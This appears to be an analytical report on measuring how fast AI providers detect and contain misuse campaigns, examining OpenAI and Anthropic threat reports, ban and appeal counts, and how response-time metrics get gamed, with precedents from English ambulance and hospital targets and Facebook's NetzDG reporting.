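Some providers already rate severity. OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian influence operation in Latin America and rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign content with it. The rating therefore reflects more than what the model contributed. Such a rating may be sensible for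 deciding which cases to investigate first, but it's less useful for judging how much harm a delay at OpenAI caused.

Rating severity by damage can also distort the average, because damage depends partly on how fast the provider acts. If a provider stops a dangerous group on its first day, it may rate the case as minor because no harm has happened yet. Its severe category will then contain mainly cases it caught late, so its average for severe cases will look very slow. Sorting campaigns by the actor's goal and capability would allow a better comparison of speed.

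### Counting shares and harmful output

Instead of an average, a provider could publish the share of campaigns it contained within a fixed time of first abusive use, similar to GitLab's measure. This helps only if the denominator includes the campaigns the provider missed. Suppose A and B contain each campaign on the day they detect it. Out of all 100 campaigns, A contains 40% within 30 days and B contains 90%. If each counts only the campaigns it detected, both report 100%.

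The score also depends on the time limit. B finds its slower cases on day 30, so with a limit of 29 days instead of 30, A and B would both score 40%. Publishing the share at several limits, such as 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, would show how the score changes with the limit.

Time is also a rough guide to harm. One campaign might get 10,000 harmful answers in two days, while another gets 180 in two months. A provider that keeps its records can count the harmful answers it served before containment. This also gives the provider credit for requests the model refused, because they aren't included in the count. Moore and Clayton took a similar approach to phishing when they studied how many visitors the sites attracted. They concluded that removing the sites helped but was too slow to prevent all the harm.

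Harmful outputs should be counted separately by type, since one working exploit can do more damage than thousands of spam messages. The counts should also include an estimate for missed campaigns. For example, if every campaign at providers A and B got 100 harmful answers a day, detected campaigns got 4,000 from A and 154,000 from B, which makes B look nearly 40 times as bad. But if each missed campaign ran for 180 days, adding A's 60 missed campaigns and B's 10 raises the totals to 1,084,000 for A and 334,000 for B.

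### Measures that survive

Several measures can still support a fair comparison, if their assumptions hold and analysts compare similar kinds of campaigns.

| Measure | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Time to contain, using a Kaplan–Meier curve for open cases | Cases still open would take about as long as earlier ones that had lasted equally long, and the provider has found most of each campaign's accounts |
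| Share of outsiders' cases that the provider had already detected | Outsiders found the cases independently, the cases resemble the rest, and the provider's dates show what it knew before any tip |
| Share of all campaigns contained within 1, 7, 30 and 90 days | The estimate of missed campaigns is sound, and analysts compare groups of the same age |
| Harmful output served before containment, by type of misuse | The provider kept its records, uses the same definition of harmful as others, and estimates the output of missed campaigns |
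| Share of seeded tests detected within a fixed time | The imitation campaigns resemble real ones, and the provider can't recognise them as tests |

The simplest way to account for missed campaigns is to measure what share of the campaigns found by outsiders the provider had already detected, because this doesn't require an estimate of the total. If the provider had already detected 12 of 20 such campaigns, its share is 60%. If it had detected nine of them within 30 days of first abusive use, its 30-day share is 45%. But distinguishing a share of 60% from one of 80% takes about 100 cases per provider, and outsiders would struggle to find that many independently because they rarely know which model a campaign used. Seeded tests, which are authorised, harmless imitations of campaigns, avoid this problem because the testers choose which provider to test.

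## How response-time figures are gamed

Every measure of a provider's speed, including seeded tests, assumes that the provider keeps honest records and handles the measured cases like any others. These assumptions are less likely to hold once customers or regulators care about the figure, because gaming it (improving the figure without speeding up the work) is often easier than responding faster.

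The evidence of gaming comes from ambulance services, hospitals and social networks. It includes no documented case involving an AI provider, but providers have published so few response times that they have had little opportunity to game them, and the same methods would work on their figures.

Suppose a provider contained ten campaigns last quarter, six in 2 days each and four in 12 days each, for an average time to contain of 6 days. The table shows how each method would change that average. Only hasty bans would close a real campaign's accounts sooner.

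| Method | Reported average | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Start late: open each case a day after work on it begins | 5 days | The date of the first flag or tip |
| Stop early: count to the first ban, which came on day 2 in every case | 2 days | The date of the last ban, and the number of accounts still open after the first |
| Split or merge: count each quick campaign as three, or all four slow ones as one | 3.8 or 3.4 days | One rule for grouping accounts, which an auditor applies to a sample |
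| Add easy cases: include 30 spam accounts closed within minutes | 1.5 days | Separate figures for each type of misuse |
| Drop slow cases: reclassify two of them as minor and leave them out | 4.5 days | A numbered list of all cases, with the severity rating each had at the start |
| Perform for a test: rush only the cases that look like tests | Still 6 days, but under a day for tests | Unannounced tests that vary in design |
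| Ban hastily: close every flagged account within a day and wait for appeals | 1 day or less | Independent review of a random sample of bans |

The share of campaigns contained within three days is steadier than an average, but it's no harder to game. Here, adding the 30 spam accounts raises it from 60% to 90%.

Some of these choices, such as counting a returning fraud ring as a new campaign, can be honest if the provider applies the same rule to slow and quick cases.

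### Corrected ambulance times

From 2001, ambulance services in England had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Few met this target until 2002, when the government began giving each service a public rating of zero to three stars that depended heavily on it. Chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05.

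Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, the health service's watchdog at the time, found that staff at one service had "corrected" times of over eight minutes to times under eight. A reanalysis then plotted how many responses took each length of time at every service in England. Normally the numbers fall gradually. Where a plot dropped suddenly at eight minutes, the analysts used the responses between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. At most of the services with a significant drop, the actual number was outside the 95% range for the prediction.

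About a third of services had corrected times in this way. The corrections improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. They also show that an odd plot isn't proof of cheating, since one service had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded the times they entered by hand.

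A log that keeps the original time next to any later change would be a better check on an AI provider than looking for a similar pile-up of cases just under its 24-hour target. Even an outsider who knew the length of every case might find only two or three anywhere near the limit at a provider with 50 serious campaigns a year, too few to show a clear pattern. Ambulance services answer so many calls that a gap at eight minutes stands out. A pile-up can also be genuine, if staff hurry to finish cases that are about to miss the target.

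Bevan and Hamblin found the definitions more troubling than the corrections. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that each service decided which calls belonged in category A, and that the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, however, after whistle-blowers at one service had contacted fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded times inaccurately. Some hadn't started the clock as soon as the call came in, and some had changed a call's category after the job to fit the response time.

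An AI provider with a response-time target for its most serious campaigns could also improve its figures by downgrading campaigns that were still running after the deadline. Sometimes the downgrade would be justified, since investigators learn more as they go. If the provider published how often it downgraded cases before and after the deadline, a large difference would at least show outsiders where to look.

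### Patients waiting outside the hospital

English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood report that the share of patients who spent longer than that in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. According to official figures for 2004/05, 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported a stay that short. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and some hospitals' recording systems were over ten years old, so gaming may not explain the whole gap.

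Some hospitals facing a target to see patients within four hours kept them in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it. A related target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors also reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured performance.

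Keeping patients queued in ambulances starts the clock late, and so does leaving flags unopened until an investigator at the AI provider is free. Renaming a trolley as a bed stops the clock early, and a provider could similarly record a campaign as contained when it had limited the accounts but not closed them. In both cases, someone else may hold a better record, such as an ambulance crew's record of when it reached the hospital or a bank's record of the date it sent the provider a tip.

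Hospitals dropped slow cases as well. The National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine came to light only after pressure from outsiders. The following year, another public auditor spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An auditor of AI providers should likewise expect more mistakes than fraud, though both would mislead anyone comparing the figures.

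### Facebook's missing complaints

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, required social networks to delete manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed up to seven days for less obvious cases. Large networks also had to publish figures on complaints twice a year. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2019) gives the first of these figures, which cover early 2018.

| Network | Complaints | Posts deleted |
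|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886, about 1,704 posts | 362 |
| YouTube | 215,000 | 58,000 |
| Twitter | 265,000 | 29,000 |

YouTube and Twitter let users file NetzDG complaints directly from a post. Facebook put its NetzDG form in its Help Center, while its ordinary reporting button led to a separate process for breaches of Facebook's own rules. Facebook counted only complaints made through the form. On 2 July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million. According to *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Friehe, 2020), a statement to parliament by the office's president, the main charge was that Facebook had reported only a small part of the complaints it received, because the form was relatively hidden and hard to use.

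DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reported that Facebook argued the law was unclear. Facebook also filed an objection, so the fine was still not final in June 2020. Friehe doesn't accuse Facebook of hiding the form to improve its statistics, and poor design could produce the same incomplete count.

Facebook's low total of reported posts stood out, although its deletion rate was unremarkable. It deleted about 21% of the posts that users had reported through the form, compared with about 11% for Twitter and about 27% for YouTube. *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (Drabiniok, 2019) says the regulator also noticed that the figures didn't match those in Facebook's separate report on how it enforced its own rules.

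An AI provider could publish an impressive response time for tips by counting only those that arrive through one little-known form. It might then have only a few hundred tips to answer in half a year, and could answer them within hours while emails from fraud victims waited for weeks. Leaving cases out is sometimes proper, and EU reporting rules permit some exclusions. But the provider should give the total number of tips it received across all channels, so that readers can see how many of them the response time covers.

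### Cleaning up where regulators look

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, feared that the many scam ads on its platforms would lead Japan to make it verify advertisers' identities. Verification would probably have reduced fraud, but it would also have cost Meta revenue. Reuters found from internal company documents, in a report republished by Carrier Management (2025), that Meta began an enforcement blitz to reduce the number of scam ads but also tried to make them less "discoverable" for Japanese regulators. Its approach depended on the Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms. Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which covers the same investigation, adds that Meta tried to make the ads "not findable" and devised a "global playbook" for stalling verification rules.

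Meta denied trying to mislead anyone. In Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters*, spokesman Andy Stone says that staff regularly check Meta's ad library for scam ads, and that fewer scam ads there means fewer on the platform. The article also cites a 50% fall in scams reported by users.

Stone is right that deleting a scam ad protects the people who would have seen it, whatever the motive. But the ad library is a useful measure only if Meta removes scam ads at about the same rate whether or not regulators are likely to find them. If staff first removed the ads regulators were likely to find, regulators' search results would improve much more than the platform did. User reports are a better check because they don't depend on what a regulator searches for, although Meta collects those too and people don't report scams they fail to recognise.

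Reuters had also reported Meta's internal estimate that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission gave its preliminary view that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads, which had been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta can respond before a final decision (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). The Commission's findings focus on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, so they don't settle whether it misled the Japanese regulators.

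Staff at an AI provider could game seeded tests by learning to recognise the test accounts and dealing with them first. This would be possible if every account used the same payment card or the same kind of fake scam script. A provider could also distort its results unintentionally. If it improved its classifiers using last year's tests, it would get better at catching those tests, but perhaps not much better at catching real scammers.

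### Banning first and checking later

A provider can also shorten its response time by banning accounts before investigating them, at the expense of innocent users. Suppose its software flags 1,000 accounts, of which 900 belong to misuse campaigns and 100 to innocent users. If the provider investigates first, it takes five days and bans only the 900. If it doesn't, it can ban all 1,000 within an hour and let people appeal.

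Appeals reveal only some wrongful bans, because many innocent users will open another account or switch to a competitor instead. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 100 users appeal and 10 succeed, the provider can report that it reversed 1% of its bans, although 10% were wrong. Anthropic publishes figures on appeals, which is more useful than publishing bans alone, but a low reversal rate can result from either careful bans or an appeals process that hardly anyone uses. Facebook's experience with its complaints form suggests that a form's location can greatly affect how many people use it.

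A better method would be to have reviewers who weren't involved in the original decisions check a random sample of bans. In a sample of 200, they would find about 20 mistakes, which would put the true error rate between roughly 6% and 14%.

A provider can report a short time to contain by banning one account and never looking for the campaign's others, since containment covers only the accounts it knows about. To correct for this, providers can publish how often a contained campaign turned out to have more accounts, or came back, within the next 90 days. Tips from outsiders about campaigns marked as contained would help reveal returns the provider didn't recognise.

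### Does every target get gamed?

The economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. The people who produce the data know what it's for and change what they do. Bevan and Hood add that gaming can spread, as honest managers learn that they are worse off for reporting bad figures while others adjust theirs. Those in charge don't always want to know about the gaming, either. Nobody systematically audited the English hospital figures, and a suspicious observer might conclude that ministers preferred it that way.

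Even accurate figures can do harm if staff neglect whatever isn't measured. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. An AI provider that moved its best investigators onto cases with a published deadline might neglect the slower work of searching for campaigns that no classifier had flagged.

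These are good reasons to distrust a single published number, but the evidence doesn't justify abandoning such figures. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same eight-minute target without England's star ratings, and on average each reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Bevan and Hamblin also describe a controlled experiment in Wisconsin in which some hospitals had their results published, some received them privately and others received no report. The hospitals with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve. Keeping figures private to prevent gaming would therefore also weaken the incentive to improve.

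Not every organisation games its targets. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% did, though the true share could be higher because there were no systematic audits. According to Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*, English ambulance services have consistently missed their targets since early 2021. The pressure to meet targets may be weaker now that the star ratings are gone, but if services could easily fake success, they probably wouldn't have kept reporting failure for years.

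The case for paired measures is that two figures are harder to game when shortcuts that improve one worsen the other. A provider that bans hastily will have more wrongful bans, and one that stops investigating after the first ban will see more banned users return. Bevan and Hamblin propose a similar pairing for ambulance services, which would report both response times and how often crews restarted the heart of a patient in cardiac arrest. If response times improved and this rate didn't, someone should check how the times had improved.

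Nobody had tested that pairing when they proposed it, so the evidence is indirect. Second sources have exposed problems, as the patient survey did for hospitals and Facebook's other report did for its NetzDG figures. It is less clear whether a second measure discourages gaming. Bevan and Hood cite Holmström and Milgrom's economic model of incentives, in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent significant distortion. For example, measuring both speed and wrongful bans would still leave out campaigns that the provider never noticed.

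There is firmer evidence for audits, at least for their ability to detect gaming. Inspections and spot checks uncovered most of the English cases, but exposure doesn't always stop the practice. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room staff were still changing times up to three years later, altering nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Germany's experience is more encouraging. Friehe writes that after his office opened proceedings over the first NetzDG reports, several networks clearly improved their later ones. This is a regulator's account of its own success, but the networks faced possible fines, which may be why they responded.

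Bevan and Hood compare unannounced checks to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on. Similarly, a tester could publish the rules for testing AI providers but keep the dates and accounts secret. Bevan and Hood argue for this kind of randomness but did not test it. The best support for it is how hospitals behaved when they knew which period would count.

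A single unannounced test may not be enough, either. Friehe's staff found that networks' complaint forms differed between devices and changed often, usually reverting after a few days or weeks. They had to keep checking on several kinds of device to find out what users normally saw. An AI provider's safeguards can change just as often, so testers would need to spread their tests over the year and across the provider's chat, coding and API services.

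## What providers' own reports reveal about speed

Providers publish almost no response times, so they have had little chance to game them. Anyone judging how fast OpenAI or Anthropic acts has to rely on threat reports and enforcement counts, which the companies publish for other purposes.

### Who publishes threat reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes about forty operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI now tends to publish shorter reports more often. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October and covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used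 ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America who apparently thought the work was genuine.

Google and Microsoft also publish threat intelligence, but much of it concerns attacks on other people's systems rather than accounts they closed on their own AI services. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers were spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group using this method had automated much of its work with Claude. Meta reports on covert networks it removes from Facebook and Instagram, but this is different from reporting misuse of its AI models. It is unclear whether Meta, xAI, Mistral or the main Chinese developers publish anything comparable about their models.

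Judging providers by their own threat reports favours secretive companies, because critics can fault a provider for a slow case it describes but have no case to discuss when a provider publishes nothing.

### One interval from 46 cases

The table below shows how often OpenAI and Anthropic give the facts an outsider would need to time a campaign. Of its 46 cases, 36 have their own section in Anthropic's September 2026 report and ten come from OpenAI's reports of February, June and July 2026. The table leaves out Anthropic's distillation cases, in which other AI companies secretly trained their models on Claude's answers, because these are closer to theft than to the harms discussed so far.

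A date counts if it identifies at least the month. A lead counts if the company says anything about what prompted the case, even just "internal investigations".

| Information given | Anthropic (36 cases) | OpenAI (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first abusive use | 1 | 0 |
| Date of detection | 2 | 0 |
| Date of a ban | 4 | 0 |
| Source of the lead | 14 | 2 |
| Number of accounts | 20 | 2 |
| A return to the same service | 1 | 0 |
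| Dates for both ends of any interval from first abusive use to containment | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the 46 cases has dates for both ends of such an interval, and those dates are precise only to the month. The next table shows the cases that come closest to having a usable timeline.

| Case | First abusive use | Detection | Ban | Source of the lead | Accounts | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
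| Virology platform (Anthropic) | No date | May 2026 | May 2026 | Automated block | No number | Within days |
| Bird flu researcher (Anthropic) | No date | May 2026 | No date | Not stated | No number | Not stated |
| Drone swarm (Anthropic) | Mid-May 2026 | No date | No date | Own investigation | 9 | Not stated |
| Surveillance vendor (Anthropic) | No date | No date | June 2026 | Not stated | 1 | Not stated |
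| Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) | No date | No date | No date | Tip from OpenAI | 1 | Not stated |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa (OpenAI) | No date | No date | No date | Tip from Meta | 1 | Not stated |
| User linked to Chinese police (OpenAI) | No date, but active by mid-October 2025 | No date | No date | Not stated | 1 | Not stated |
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | No date | No date | "Earlier this year" (2026) | Tip from WhatsApp | No number | Not stated |

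The case with two dates began when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus transmits and evades the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They finished the investigation and banned all the associated accounts in the same month, so the time to contain was at most 30 days.

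The platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform again through subscriptions registered to new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists who used the platform kept reaching Claude through other companies whose contracts let them use the model without Anthropic storing the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it knew about those routes when it announced the bans internally or discovered them later. If it knew, it hadn't contained the campaign in May, and the 30-day limit applies only to the first round of bans.

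This case lacks even a time to detection. The blocked request was the first that Anthropic noticed, but the platform already had customers by then.

### Working out limits from other dates

Anthropic's report gives the period in which it disrupted all the operations, which puts a rough upper limit on exposure time in some of the other cases. A group of Russian freelancers began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. If Anthropic disrupted them by the end of August, their exposure time was at most about 15 weeks, though it could have been only two days.

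Providers' reports can also show the minimum time a misuse campaign lasted. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles. The editor also spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so if the editor wrote those claims with Claude, the misuse went on for at least nine weeks.

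OpenAI's case of the user linked to Chinese police gives a shorter minimum time from refusal to shutdown, about two weeks. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user returned with a status report at the end of the month, so the account was still open then. OpenAI published the case in February 2026 without saying when it closed the account.

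A reported date can also be ambiguous. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025" in a network of about 70 fake news sites. If Anthropic detected the network that day, the time to contain was at least 11 weeks, since the disruption came in December or later. But the sites also published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other that day, and Anthropic's investigators may have noticed the pattern months later, when they looked back through the sites. The first table therefore doesn't count this as a detection date.

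Anthropic says it discovered over 4,700 AI personas in a network of more than 20 dating apps "over a two-week window in April 2026". Those two weeks seem to be the period for which it counted the network's messages, about 2.36 million, not the time it took to find the network.

Words such as "early" are no better as evidence of speed. Anthropic says it disrupted the 70 fake news sites early, before they could build a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. "Early" here means that the campaign had reached few people. That depends on the operators' skill as well as Anthropic's speed, so unskilled operators could use Claude for a year and still be stopped "early".

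### The Cambodian scam network

OpenAI's report of 31 July 2026 on the Cambodian scam network describes the operation in detail but doesn't say when the scammers started using ChatGPT, when WhatsApp sent its lead or how many accounts OpenAI closed. The report describes the fake trading screens and forged passports that the scammers made, and places the scammers in or around Poipet, a border city known for scam compounds. It also says that some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and that others discussed escape attempts by people who may have been held there by force.

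The report dates the disruption only to "earlier this year". The bans could have come as early as the first days of January, so the lag before publication could be anything up to seven months.

Records of loan repayments and visa overstays suggest the organisation had been running for some time, though not necessarily with ChatGPT. OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the scammers to regain access, but doesn't say whether any of them tried.

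The date of WhatsApp's tip would be the most useful addition, because WhatsApp could confirm it and readers could see how long OpenAI took from the tip to the last ban.

### Where leads come from

Of the 16 cases in which the companies name a source for the lead, four began with outside tips. These came from WhatsApp, Meta, OpenAI and INPACT, a group whose All Eyes on Wagner project investigates Russian operations in Africa. This proportion can't be applied to all campaigns, because the companies often don't name a source. Anthropic gives none for 22 of its 36 cases. OpenAI mentions a lead only in the two cases where someone else supplied it, so its own staff or software may have found the other eight.

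"Internal investigations", the phrase Anthropic uses most often, is also too broad to show how well its detection worked. It could mean that a classifier flagged the account and staff opened a case that afternoon, or that an investigator came across the account after every classifier had missed it.

In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic that someone it had dealt with before was active on ChatGPT again. Anthropic then looked for similar activity and found a person using Claude to write batches of exactly 50 political tweets. Without the dates of the tip and the first batch, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic responded quickly or had missed the campaign for months.

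Providers' reports give the number of accounts more often than they give dates. In 14 of the 20 Anthropic cases that include a number, the campaign used a single account. At the other extreme, someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news for livestreams. A person who switches accounts like this can lose several and keep going, so the date of the first ban would be a poor indicator of when the campaign ended.

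One of the distillation cases shows the same problem on a larger scale. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic doesn't say whether the accounts in the second pool already existed. If they did, the operators never lost access, so the move was a failure to contain them rather than a return.

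### How the companies choose their cases

Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, and its biology section shows some of what this kind of selection leaves out. Staff searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The section describes five cases, chosen to illustrate difficult judgements about research that could serve both medicine and weapons.

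Those five were hard to recognise because the researchers could plausibly have been developing treatments. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Another customer, working through a reseller, took about an hour to have Claude draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic doesn't give an average, and these two cases couldn't produce a meaningful one.

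A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if researchers select accounts by how much evidence each one left. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, all of which left enough detail to classify. An account that Anthropic bans after two requests may not leave that much, while one that runs for two months probably will. The study therefore probably contains too few of Anthropic's fastest bans.

This also limits what we can learn from its results about how far attackers had got. Few of the accounts had used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. One explanation is that Anthropic often bans attackers before they reach the later stages. Guru and colleagues suggest another, that attackers use models mostly for preparation and do the later work themselves. The study doesn't report how long each account was active, which might have helped to show which explanation is right.

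The median account had used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was stopping people at the same speed. If Anthropic had started banning half of its attackers within an hour, most of those accounts would have had too little activity to enter the study, and the median could have stayed at 16.

The dataset is still valuable for its main purpose, learning how attackers use AI. It contains 13,873 observations of techniques, and Guru and colleagues are open about the selection. They found that the most dangerous attackers often look ordinary by the usual measures, such as the number of techniques they use. This matters for interpreting speed because it suggests that the worst campaigns may be among the hardest to notice.

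### From 690,000 bans to 11.4 million

Enforcement counts avoid the problem of selected cases by including everyone. Anthropic has published its total for four half-years.

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The latest count of bans, which Anthropic (2026) published on its transparency page in July, is nearly eight times the previous one and works out to about 63,000 a day. Staff could hardly have investigated each ban, so automated systems presumably made nearly all the decisions.

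The campaigns in the threat report account for very few of these bans. The 20 cases for which Anthropic gives a number add up to 78 accounts. The distillation campaigns used fake accounts in bulk, but the numbers Anthropic gives for Alibaba's first pool, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu add up to only about 12,000, or roughly a thousandth of the bans in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic doesn't divide the 11.4 million by reason, so several explanations are possible. Claude may have gained many more users, or a larger share of them may have broken the rules. Anthropic also widened its list of grounds for a ban after the August 2025 edition of the page. The list now covers its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include both ransomware gangs and people who use Claude for homework in unsupported countries.

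Anthropic has also started asking users to prove who they are if it sees signs that they are reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. This could add many bans without changing how quickly the company spots fraud or hacking.

Faster detection could also have contributed. Suppose a reseller needs 100 working accounts at all times. If the provider bans each account after ten days, the reseller has to replace ten a day, which leads to about 1,800 bans in half a year. If the provider acts ten times as fast and bans each account after one day, there will be about 18,000 bans in the same period.

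But a clean-up of old accounts would have the same effect on the total. If Anthropic had discovered in March that a million accounts had been breaking its regional rules for a year, closing them would have added a million very late bans. Readers couldn't tell from the total which had happened. The fall to 690,000 in early 2025 is just as hard to interpret, since it might mean fewer fake accounts, stricter checks at sign-up or weaker enforcement.

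### What the appeals add

Anthropic also publishes how many banned users appealed and how many won. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. An earlier edition listed 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, or about 3%.

More hasty bans would increase successful appeals, but so would a fairer appeals process or a change in the kinds of bans people appeal. Someone banned after an identity check may be able to resolve the problem by sending a document, whereas a scammer with a long record of fake dating messages can offer little in their defense. If Anthropic now bans more people for problems they can fix, more appeals will succeed even if its software is no less accurate.

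Anthropic doesn't say whether the 42,000 successful appeals were all among the 398,000 it received in those six months. Some could have arrived in 2025, and some appeals that arrived in June were probably still waiting for an answer. If many were waiting, the eventual success rate will be higher than 11%.

Providers also need to reverse wrongful bans quickly, since a wrongly banned business may lose customers every day until it regains its account. The totals don't show whether Anthropic reversed those 42,000 bans within an hour or after three months. A provider that responds to attackers in minutes but takes weeks to correct its own mistakes could report the same ban and appeal counts as one that does the opposite.

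### Child safety reports, and counts at other companies

The most informative count on Anthropic's page is of its reports of child sexual abuse. American companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes them to the police. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026 and divides most of them by how it found the material. Hash-matching, which recognises known files, accounted for 12,614, and a classifier that looks for new material accounted for 2,018. Another 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

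This breakdown at least separates easy detection from hard detection. Hash-matching can flag a known file as soon as someone uploads it, so a provider whose reports nearly all come from this method could be very fast on average and still miss new material. A similar breakdown of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would show how many followed an investigation and how many came from an automatic rule.

Even if OpenAI and Google each published a total number of bans, the totals wouldn't be directly comparable because the companies have different rules for closing accounts. An account that Google has limited or suspended may be just as useless to a scammer as one that Anthropic has banned, but a count of bans would omit the Google account. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in one quarter counts a different kind of action. The ratio between any two of these numbers would have no clear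 meaning.

### Why the companies leave things out

Both companies say they publish threat reports to help others recognise the same attackers. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it wanted to help industry, governments and the public identify and disrupt foreign influence operations. Anthropic also says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Describing a new technique serves those purposes better than describing another ordinary scam, so it makes sense for the companies to choose unusual cases.

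In the biology cases, Anthropic withholds the countries, the institutions and some of the agents involved. It doesn't claim the scientists meant harm, and it thinks identifying them could put them in danger.

None of these reasons explains why reports omit dates, but there is a plausible security argument for doing so. An attacker who knows exactly when a provider opened a case may be able to work out which request exposed the campaign and avoid it next time. A provider that published separate intervals for each of its services could also reveal which ones it monitors least closely.

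The companies don't apply that argument consistently. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI wrote that a Russian-speaking user had edited a particular article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, one day before it appeared online. The operators can work out from this exactly which session OpenAI had seen. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days of one distillation campaign. Both companies evidently have detailed, dated records and are willing to publish parts of them. An attacker would learn much less from reading that a case took "between one and four weeks" to detect than from the date of an individual session.

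Providers may also leave out detection times because long ones are embarrassing, though this doesn't require bad faith. An investigator who has spent a month untangling a network may naturally write about the network rather than the year in which nobody noticed it. The same incentive may affect which intervals companies do disclose. The clearest one for the 2025 espionage campaign, an upper limit of two weeks to detection, was short enough to reflect well on Anthropic, and it appeared in testimony to Congress rather than in the threat report.

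### What the reports are good for

Threat reports are poor evidence of speed, but they are still useful because they have revealed some campaigns that outsiders could barely have imagined from public evidence. For example, the status reports from the user linked to Chinese police described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators then found the campaign's unusual Japanese hashtag on several websites, in posts dating from late October 2025. Anyone can check those posts without trusting OpenAI's account of the conversation.

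Other investigators had sometimes already found the actors that providers reported. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It linked the account to S2T, a surveillance company that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had investigated in 2023. The system closely matched a brochure that the journalists had found in leaked files. Such overlaps make it less likely that the companies are exaggerating their cases, but don't show how quickly anyone acted.

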